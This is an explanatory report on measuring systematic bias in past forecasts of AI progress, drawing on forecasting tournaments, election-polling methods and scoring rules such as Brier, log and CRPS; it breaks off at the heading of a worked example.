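# Scoring Past Forecasts of AI Progress for Systematic Bias

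## Forecasts of AI progress and what counts as systematic bias

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will reach some milestone, or how much they will change work and the economy. Researchers, hobbyists, company executives and policy analysts have made them for decades. Many forecasts from the early 2020s have now come due, so people can check whether the errors lean consistently one way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and thinks the errors do lean one way, with nearly everyone expecting too little progress.

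One forecast that missed badly came out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make predictions, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). The tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, rewarded accurate forecasts as well as persuasive arguments. One question asked for the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%, according to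 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

That alone does not show that superforecasters lean toward pessimism about AI, because events with a probability of 2.3% do happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If such a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of forty unrelated events, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will happen. Someone who searches the list afterwards for the most embarrassing forecast will therefore usually find something.

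Besides the olympiad result, progress on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, also surprised the tournament's forecasters: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models actually reached, while domain experts assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck than one, but they are not independent evidence, since the same rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them.

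These forecasters greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with a known outcome, so an overall accuracy score would have hidden the superforecasters' worse performance on AI.

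### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Five kinds of source have left records worth scoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes how most of them work.

- Researcher surveys ask people who publish in the field for a probability or a date, and the organisers report the median answer. Respondents know the technology but have little riding on the answer, and the pool may hold too many optimists, because optimists are likelier to have chosen the field.
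- Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the predictions of anyone who cares to take part. Participants earn points or money for accuracy, either through a market or through a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rewards work less well on questions decades away, where a bettor's money stays locked up and a trader with a stake in AI companies can move a thin market.
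- Standing expert panels put questions to a panel again and again over years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the main example, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. A panel member can lose face: Todd joined in August 2025 and has since published an account of which forecasts failed.
- Company leaders name dates in essays, interviews and letters to governments, often with no probability attached. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Bold forecasts help a company raise money and recruit, and Sarma and colleagues point to a circularity here, since the firms with the most aggressive timelines are often the ones investing most.
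- Scenarios are dated stories of one path into the future, and their numbers come out along the way. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Todd notes that it follows the path its authors thought most likely, which runs faster than their median forecast. Vivid detail wins such authors readers, and it also gives critics a public timetable to check.

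Incentives like these suggest a possible source of bias but don't establish that the bias exists. Company leaders have strong reasons to exaggerate, yet Todd found their forecasts only slightly too optimistic over a period in which superforecasters, who had no product to sell, predicted much slower progress than occurred.

### Capability, date and impact

A capability forecast predicts how well AI will perform by a given date. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Capability forecasts are the simplest to check because the forecast and the outcome are numbers on the same scale.

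A date forecast predicts the year in which a given milestone will be reached. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class (a short list of famous problems, each with a million-dollar award) in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The milestones available for scoring are disproportionately the ones that came early. Researchers in a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and nobody can yet tell whether that date is too early or too late.

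Impact forecasts concern developments outside the laboratory, such as revenue, jobs, economic growth and public concern about AI. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This underestimate was much smaller than the one on FrontierMath. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

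The pattern makes sense if AI capabilities and their economic effects arrive at different times. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into everyday products, and when productivity or labour markets measurably change. The gaps can be long, as when American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, although software spreads much faster than factory wiring did. So a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or better) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

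### Error, bias and noise

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, each predict the best score any AI system will reach on four benchmarks by the end of the year. The numbers are invented.

| Benchmark | Score reached (%) | Anna's forecast | Anna's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42 | +8 | 40 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 68 | −8 |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | +6 | 34 | +6 |
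| 4 | 70 | 62 | +8 | 78 | −8 |
| Average, with sign | | | +8 | | 0 |
| Average, ignoring sign | | | 8 | | 8 |

Anna and Ben each miss by 8 points on average, so their forecasts are equally good if direction doesn't matter. But Anna's forecasts were all too low, so if she predicts 55 on a fifth benchmark, 63 is a better guess. A similar correction wouldn't improve Ben's forecasts.

Error is the gap between forecast and outcome on one question. Bias is the part of the error that would persist over many similar questions, and noise is the part that changes from question to question and averages out. The difference matters when someone pools forecasts. Averaging a hundred forecasts removes most of the error if that error is independent noise, but if every forecaster has a bias of 8 points too low, the average is still 8 points too low and looks like a consensus. When every forecasting group leans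 the same way, the common part of their average error is their shared bias.

Bias has to be estimated from a forecaster's errors, and a short run of errors can mislead. A forecaster who is equally likely to err in either direction still has a one-in-eight chance of missing in the same direction in four forecasts out of four. Anna's record is therefore suggestive at best, and it would be even weaker evidence if the four benchmarks measured much the same skill, as the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament partly did.

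Signed error is the outcome minus the forecast on a stated scale, so a positive error means the forecaster underestimated progress. Todd's FrontierMath forecast had an error of +62 points with three months left in the forecast period. For dates, costs and other measures where a lower number means more progress, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, which keeps the sign's meaning the same. The researchers' forecast of 2054 for solving a major mathematical problem has an error of +28 years if the 2026 solution holds up, and the superforecasters' hydrogen price forecast has an error of −$3 a kilogram. Pollsters usually subtract the election result from the poll, the reverse of the first definition here, so signs in the polling literature need more care.

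### Two tools from election polling

Pollsters have been separating bias from noise for much longer than AI forecasters have, and two of their ideas also apply to AI forecasts. The first is total survey error, a framework that splits a survey's error into parts due to who answered and parts due to how the pollster obtained and processed the answers. Survey statisticians developed it to focus on the gaps between sampling theory and practice, as Groves and Lyberg (2010) explain in *Total survey error*. The second is that a larger sample does not remove bias. The standard example, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe in *balance*, is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine approached 10 million Americans, got about 2.4 million replies and forecast a decisive win for Alfred Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, who then won in a landslide. Its lists of magazine readers, telephone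 owners and club members missed many poorer voters, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error, which was negligible with 2.4 million replies, so more replies of the same sort would not have helped.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most reported margins implied. Andrew Gelman, a co-author, agrees in a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026) that the factor of two is not a general rule. The polls for any one election also shared an error, about 2 points on average, probably because firms have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote.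 Across all the elections, however, the errors centred on zero, favouring neither party.

This is a concern when scoring AI forecasts, because pollsters can all miss in the same direction in one election without having a lasting bias. As evidence of lasting bias, forecasts from the AI boom of the 2020s may be closer to polls from one election than to polls from 608.

Repeated errors in the same direction can be hard to interpret. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the American professional association for survey researchers, found that polls overstated the Democratic margin by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. In the midterm elections between those years, the average error was only 0.1 points toward the Democrats (2018) and 0.6 toward the Republicans (2022). Bias can affect forecasts of one kind of contest but not another, which is a good reason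 to score capability, date and impact forecasts separately.

The other idea is the house effect, the steady lean of one polling firm, or "house", relative to the others. Smith (1978), in *In Search of House Effects*, looked for cases where different American survey organisations asked the same question at about the same time. Ten of 33 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, but Smith could explain several of them without any house effect. In one case the two organisations named the presidential candidates in a different order. In another, the oil crisis had probably shifted opinion on environmental spending between the two surveys. The clearest remaining house effect was that Roper recorded more "don't know" answers. Two groups of AI forecasters can likewise look different only because they answered in different months or read different wording.

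Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, extended the idea using 66 polls by five organisations from the run-up to Australia's 2004 federal election. Compared with the election result, one mostly face-to-face series and one online series had large biases, while the three telephone series did reasonably well. An earlier version of the analysis, from before the vote, had assumed that the organisations' biases would cancel out, which the result did not support. Comparing polling organisations with one another shows only their relative biases, so detecting a bias they all share requires an actual outcome.

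Pollsters learn the outcome quickly because an election has a fixed date and an official count. Each cycle brings dozens of contests, and a firm that keeps missing has commercial reasons to change its methods. AI forecasters wait much longer. By mid-2025, only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Someone also has to decide each question's outcome by a stated rule, a step known as resolution, and the evidence is seldom as clear as a vote count. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence have been resolved.

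### Why the direction matters

Suppose a government needs three years to build a team that can test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and forecasters expect those abilities in 2032. If the government accepts that date, the work can wait until 2029. If the same forecasters' dates have been three years too late on average, the work should start in 2026. If their errors have been just as large but scattered in both directions, the government would do better to keep 2032 as its central date, plan for a wide range of dates, and keep checking.

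Sarma and colleagues list the harms of preparing too late, such as dangerous systems in use without safeguards, and of preparing too early, such as money diverted from present problems and rules that favour large incumbents over start-ups. They recommend basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities and labour policy on observed economic effects. It therefore matters whether a bias is in forecasts of capabilities or in forecasts of economic effects. If forecasters underestimate benchmark scores, a planner who moves the expected date of mass unemployment forward by the same amount is correcting for an error in economic forecasts that nobody has shown.

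## Choosing which forecasts to score and settling what happened

Before anyone can measure bias, someone has to decide which forecasts to count and what the outcome of each one was. Either decision can create a lean that the forecasters never had, or hide one that they did have. A fixed order of work helps:

1. Fix the list of forecasts before looking at any outcomes, using a rule such as "every question in this survey" or "every dated prediction in this person's essays from 2024".
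2. Copy down the exact wording of each forecast, its date, its probability or range, and where things stood that day.
3. Write the resolution rule: which evidence will settle the question, by what deadline, and what happens if the evidence never appears.
4. After the deadline, apply the rule and save the evidence.
5. Log every dispute, with the result under each reading.

Forecasting platforms routinely do much of this. Metaculus tries to make clear beforehand which outcomes count, but it still annuls about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system in which AI agents write and resolve questions. An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the system's resolutions and found four errors: a false yes, a false no, and two questions that should have been annulled.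 Errors that rare, going both ways, would add noise to a track record but little bias.

Remarks in speeches and interviews are harder to score, because the scorer usually has to write the rule after the outcome is known. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's five-year forecast was about the software's capability, and the Ledger's rule tests its impact on radiologists' jobs. The forecast may well have failed on its own terms too, but employment figures don't measure how well the software performed.

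### How the list itself can lean

The Ledger logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve, and one of those had come true. Loud predictions tend to be bold, and people keep quoting them because they failed, so a list like this would make optimists look bad in almost any period. The same effect can make sceptics look bad. After AI's run of mathematical results in 2026, Todd recalled that the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of that progress as "pure fantasy".

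One way to avoid this is to score people's less famous predictions. The blog Cold Takes describes an exercise that did this for well-known authors by excluding predictions from their fiction.

Scorers also drop vague claims. AI Prophecy Index, a public scorecard, marks a prediction right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough. That is reasonable, but the remaining claims may not be typical. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks that AI might or might not manage by the end of the year. Cotra acknowledges in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that these tasks may not be typical, because they were chosen partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems. Developers can use a clear test of success to train a model, so scoring only precise tasks will probably make forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress.

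Questions about new benchmarks have a similar effect. Designers want room for improvement, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which describes benchmarks as "born impossible", recommends that the best current models start at between 0.1% and 10%. A score of 2% has little room to fall but can rise a long way quickly. On FrontierMath, the best score went from about 2% to 24% within two months of publication. Sarma and colleagues point out that many leading models have clustered in the high 80s on the older MMLU benchmark, so a question about MMLU could hardly produce a large underestimate now. Forecasters can allow for this, so new benchmarks don't automatically lead to underestimates, but a list made up of them mostly tests whether people foresee the period of fastest improvement.

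Yes/no questions can bias the record in the opposite direction. About 30% of those on Metaculus resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a forecaster who moves toward 50% when unsure will seem to expect too much change, whatever they believe about AI.

### Scoring before the deadline

Suppose that in January someone forecasts that the best score on a benchmark will be 60% on 31 December. The best score to date can only rise, so if it reaches 65% in September, the forecast is already too low. If it is 35% in September, the forecast looks too high, but a new model could still reach 60% by December. A scorer working in October can therefore mark some forecasts as too low but can't yet mark any as too high.

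This can mislead badly. In an invented example, 100 forecasts each cover a different benchmark. Every benchmark score starts the year at 20% and climbs at a steady rate, and every forecast is for 60% at the end of the year. The forecasters are unbiased, with year-end errors that average exactly zero.

| Number of forecasts | Best score, 30 September | Status, 30 September | Best score, 31 December | Final signed error |
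|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | Too low | 80% | +20 |
| 30 | 53% | Open | 64% | +4 |
| 30 | 47% | Open | 56% | −4 |
| 20 | 35% | Open | 40% | −20 |

A scorer who publishes on 30 September has 20 settled forecasts, all of them too low. If each miss were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be about one in a million, so the scorer might announce very strong evidence of bias. Three months later, 50 of the forecasts have turned out too low and 50 too high, by the same amounts.

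Early results are still useful. If every benchmark had climbed just as steadily but finished 10 points higher, 50 of the 100 forecasts, instead of 20, would already have been too low by 30 September. Scorers can therefore check for bias by comparing the share of *all* the forecasts that progress has overtaken with the share it would have overtaken by that date if the group were unbiased. Calculating the second share requires an assumption about how progress is spread over the year, which many scorecards leave out.

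This is a problem for Todd's October 2026 review, which included many forecasts for the end of that year. The FrontierMath miss that Todd reports is real and can only grow. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, the one that might prove too high, can't be scored until the year is over. Counting the misses in each direction in October was therefore bound to favour the conclusion that people had expected too little.

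Yes/no forecasts have the same asymmetry. A prediction that AI will do something by December can come true in August but can't fail until December, so the early results are hits for people who expect fast progress and misses for sceptics. Cotra scored the ten tasks on 13 August, five months before the deadline. AI had clearly done two of them: systems had finished Pokémon games, and several had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the ten could yet count as a failure, not even organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra thought AI was far from managing. Cotra improved on a simple count by also judging the open tasks, and found mathematics well ahead of the forecasts but logistics and video roughly on track. The overall estimate that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected depends on those judgements as well as on the two early successes.

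Questions that resolved early can also get into a list without anyone noticing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040. Likewise, if a researcher collects every question that has resolved so far, any with a distant deadline will be there only because the event happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has it too, to a lesser degree. It asked for a year, so it had an answer in 2025 only because AI had succeeded by then.

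Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the scorer could verify every possible answer on the scoring date. For most AI forecasts, that means waiting until the deadline has passed.

### How resolution choices move the result

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The organisers wrote detailed rules in advance but still had to make awkward choices at the end, some of which matter when checking the forecasts for bias.

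OSWorld tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. In its review of the survey, the research group Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error, from +6.3 points to +12.6. Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* paid out on the 70–80% range, but the earlier figure would have meant a payout on 60–70%.

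Those traders had also argued over whether scores on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, should count. One pointed out that the revision had raised one model's score from 28% to about 36% and lowered another's from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, at first wanted to use scores from the original version, or the best available estimate of them. A trader later reported that Verified scores did count. The ordinary version kept changing too. An update in July altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web.

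A change in benchmark version can make a forecast look biased when it isn't. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a system can complete half the time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an old and a new version of its test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a forecaster who predicted the right pace on the old version would look too slow on the new one. With only seven systems, this estimate is rough, and the plausible range is from just over 2 to about 2.6. Costa argues more broadly that a score depends on the benchmark version, the set-up around the model, the computing budget and the grading method as well as the model. A resolution rule should therefore specify all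 of these.

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human result. The survey question covered all seven problems, but the final score of 1.13 came from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Its score on all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The median forecast was 1.1, so whether forecasters expected too much or too little may depend on the two missing problems. Epoch AI adds that other strong models might have scored higher if tested.

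Missing tasks don't always matter this much. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the winning result came from 39 of the 40 tasks, of which the model solved 32, as Cotra noted in an earlier Planned Obsolescence post. That score is 82%, and it would be 80% if the missing task counted as a failure or 82.5% if it counted as a success. Calculating the result both ways takes a minute and shows whether the missing tasks matter.

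Another group of questions was about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. One was whether the level for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, would rise from medium to high, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. OpenAI also changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported in May that the question on those risks would probably be marked ambiguous too. By the end of the year the organisers had resolved that question as yes. Forecasters had put the chance at 30%, so this decision added an underestimate to the record. Questions built on a scale that a company can rewrite are risky, and a scorer who annuls one should still list it.

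Starting values need as much care as outcomes. The survey's starting score for FrontierMath, about 24%, came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for the same starting model was nearer 19%. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's starting score, or 22 from Epoch AI's. The starting revenue for three AI companies, $4.7 billion, included an August figure for OpenAI. A December estimate of the total is $6.4 billion, which makes the rise to $30.4 billion less than fivefold instead of more than sixfold.

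### Grading one's own forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 predictions he had made about 2009 as correct, or 86%. In Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 predictions from one of Kurzweil's books, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". In a separate group of volunteers, 30% were. Both groups found slightly more than a tenth of the predictions impossible to decide.

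Kurzweil's leniency probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since the lists weren't the same. Even dividing a text into predictions takes judgement. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50% to a prediction that many readers would call wrong. The 12-point difference between the two groups of volunteers is also a reason not to treat any outside grade as the truth.

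Forecasters can grade themselves more carefully than Kurzweil did. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next 12 months. A year later it grades them without editing the original wording and gives a reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. For the 2025 predictions alone, the scores are 20% and 45%. The report advises readers to be suspicious of its partial verdicts, which seems right.

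Forecasters know better than anyone else what they meant. Cotra had predicted that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write such a paper. Cotra decided that the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", because the mathematics was what mattered. An outsider following the wording might have left the forecast open, so Cotra graded it more harshly than the wording required.

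It helps if the forecaster explains in advance what a forecast means and someone else applies the rule for judging it. When one person has to do both, disclosing this is the next best option. Lifland stayed anonymous on the AI Digest leaderboard because of a role in choosing both the scoring method and the resolutions, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Outside graders may also be biased, because they may want a striking headline or hold strong views about AI, and they usually choose which forecasts to score. The Ledger limits the influence of its graders by publishing its grading rules, evidence and changes of verdict, and by having two AI models check its verdicts blind. These steps don't correct for starting with the most prominent predictions.

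### Checking someone else's scorecard

- Who chose the forecasts, and did they already know the outcomes?
- How many forecasts did the scorer drop as vague, ambiguous or annulled? Would the verdict survive if they had all gone the other way?
- Have all the deadlines passed? If not, ignore any comparison between the number of forecasts that were too low and the number that were too high.
- Does each rule test what the forecaster predicted, or something easier to measure?
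- Do the starting value and the outcome come from the same version, the same tasks and the same evaluator?
- Did the grader have forecasts of their own on the list?
- Can a reader see the wording, the evidence and any changed verdicts, and regrade the doubtful cases?

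## Measuring the size and direction of the error

After fixing the list of forecasts and settling the outcomes, a scorer measures the size and direction of the errors. The standard scoring rules measure only the size. A bad score can come from expecting too little progress or too much, so detecting bias also requires other measures.

### Scoring yes/no forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

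Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, so their Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. The domain experts said 8.6% and scored 0.84.

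The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Log scores closer to 0 are better, and a 50% forecast always gets −0.69. On the olympiad question the superforecasters scored ln(0.023) = −3.77 and the experts −2.45. The gap is much clearer than in the Brier scores because the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A 0% forecast for an event that then happened would score minus infinity. The organisers of an American flu-forecasting contest avoided this by cutting scores off at −10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the cut-off makes the rule improper.

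A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 50% or 90%. If the score were the unsquared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, they would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so they would score better by exaggerating.

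Neither the Brier score nor the log score shows whether a forecaster expects too much or too little progress. Suppose Anna gives 30% to an AI milestone that happens, and Ben gives 70% to one that doesn't. Both get a Brier score of 0.49 and a log score of −1.20, although Anna underestimated progress and Ben overestimated it.

### Scoring forecasts of a number

Many AI forecasts are about a number, such as a benchmark score, and careful forecasters give a spread of possible values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole spread with the outcome:

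CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

The continuous ranked probability score is the integral of (F(x) − H(x))² over all x, where F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and H(x) is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best score on a benchmark is equally likely to be any value from 40% to 80%, and the outcome is 70%. F rises in a straight line from 0 at 40% to 0.75 at 70%, so the range below the outcome adds 40 × 0.75³ / 3 = 5.6 points. The range above it adds 40 × 0.25³ / 3 = 0.2, for a total of 5.8 points.

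If the outcome is 50% instead, the two parts swap places and the total is again 5.8, so the CRPS doesn't show the direction of the error either. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is just the absolute error, according to *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020). A single forecast of 60% would therefore score 10 in both cases, which is worse than the 5.8 for the forecast that included uncertainty.

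Many surveys collect only a range, such as an 80% interval. Bracher and colleagues recommend the interval score for these. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster left outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 72.6%, a range of 45–70% scores 25 + 10 × 2.6 = 51, while a wider range of 40–75% contains the outcome and scores 35.

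Because the penalties for misses above and below the range are separate terms, a scorer can report each one and get some idea of the error's direction. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still have unequal totals, so Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* against treating a large total on one side as proof of bias.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecast scores better when all of them were too low. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and the other on 80, when the outcome is 190. The log score favours the forecast of 60 because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. An average of interval scores favours the forecast of 80 because it was closer. A planner who had to prepare for 190 would probably have been better off with the forecast of 80.

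### Measures that show direction

The signed error keeps the direction, but averaging it over several questions only makes sense if errors of the same size mean roughly the same thing. Percentage points often fail this test. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark removes a fifth of the failures, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes more than nine-tenths of them. Log-odds allow for this:

Log-odds of a score s = ln(s / (100 − s))

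The signed error is the log-odds of the outcome minus the log-odds of the forecast. If the forecast was 50% and the outcome was 60%, the error is 0.41. If the forecast was 89% and the outcome was 99%, it is 2.50. The scale can't be used at the extremes, since a forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds. It also assumes that a score of 100% is possible, even when some of a benchmark's questions are faulty.

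Revenue has no upper limit, so its error is better measured with a log ratio, ln(outcome / forecast). The logarithm makes overestimates and underestimates symmetrical. A forecast of $10 billion when the outcome is $20 billion has an error of +0.69, and a forecast of $20 billion when the outcome is $10 billion has an error of −0.69. As percentages of the forecast, those errors would be +100% and −50%, and their average of +25% would wrongly suggest a bias.

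When forecasts are dates, an error in years doesn't account for how far ahead people were looking. Suppose two surveys in 2025 ask about different milestones. One group expects its milestone in 2035 and it happens in 2027, while the other expects its milestone in 2065 and it happens in 2057. Both errors are +8 years, but the first group expected to wait five times as long as it did, and the second only 1.25 times as long.

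Those multiples are pace ratios, meaning the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast implied. A ratio above 1 means the forecast underestimated progress. The ratio also works for scores. If a forecaster expects a score to rise from 20% to 60% in a year and it ends the year at 50%, the pace ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The ratio is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on the starting value.

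A cruder measure, which needs no scale, is to count how many outcomes land above a group's median forecasts. If those forecasts are unbiased, about half should. One very large miss can't dominate the count, but a miss of half a point matters as much as a miss of 20 points.

When forecasters give a full probability distribution, a scorer can find the percentile at which each outcome landed. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues turn this into a bias measure, 1 − 2F(y), where F(y) is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome y. It runs from −1, when the whole forecast was below the outcome, to +1, when the whole forecast was above it. Reversing the sign matches the convention that positive means underestimated progress. The forecaster who spread a forecast evenly from 40% to 80% then gets +0.5 if the outcome is 70% and −0.5 if it is 50%, although the CRPS is 5.8 in both cases.

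Yes/no forecasts also have a signed error, o − p, where o is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the forecast probability. It is positive whenever the event happens, so the error on a single question can't show bias. A scorer has to average it over many questions, all worded so that "yes" means more progress. Otherwise, if a forecaster underestimates progress, their errors on "AI will reach 80%" and "AI will stay below 80%" cancel out.

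### Calibration and coverage

To check calibration, a scorer gathers all the forecasts near, say, 60% and counts how often the events happened. If the events really happen 70% of the time, the 10-point gap reaches two standard errors only after about 100 independent questions.

For ranges, the equivalent check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. An 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Low coverage can mean the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, so a scorer should count the misses above and below separately.

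In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) poses about 30 questions to readers on what AI systems will be able to do in the coming years. Readers give a probability for half of the questions, and for the other half they give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. They could ask for an email every January from 2026 to 2030 on how their predictions were holding up.

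With 15 such ranges, a calibrated reader should expect one or two misses, and will have four or more about 6% of the time. One reader's results are therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Carlini's instructions also don't ask readers to leave a 5% chance on each side of the range. A reader who leaves the whole 10% above it should expect more misses above than below.

Wide ranges alone can produce high coverage. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 90% intervals from a 2016 survey of AI experts had failed only once by the time of writing, on the video game Angry Birds. That is impressive only if the intervals were narrow enough to be useful. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues say the usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp (narrow) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

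The percentiles at which outcomes fall in their forecast distributions show both bias and ranges of the wrong width. Outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles if the forecasts are calibrated. They cluster at one end if the forecasts are biased, at both ends if the ranges are too narrow, and in the middle if the ranges are too wide. Formal tests of evenness assume that the errors are independent, so Bosse, Gruson and colleagues advise against them in most practical cases.

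### A worked example: the AI Digest survey

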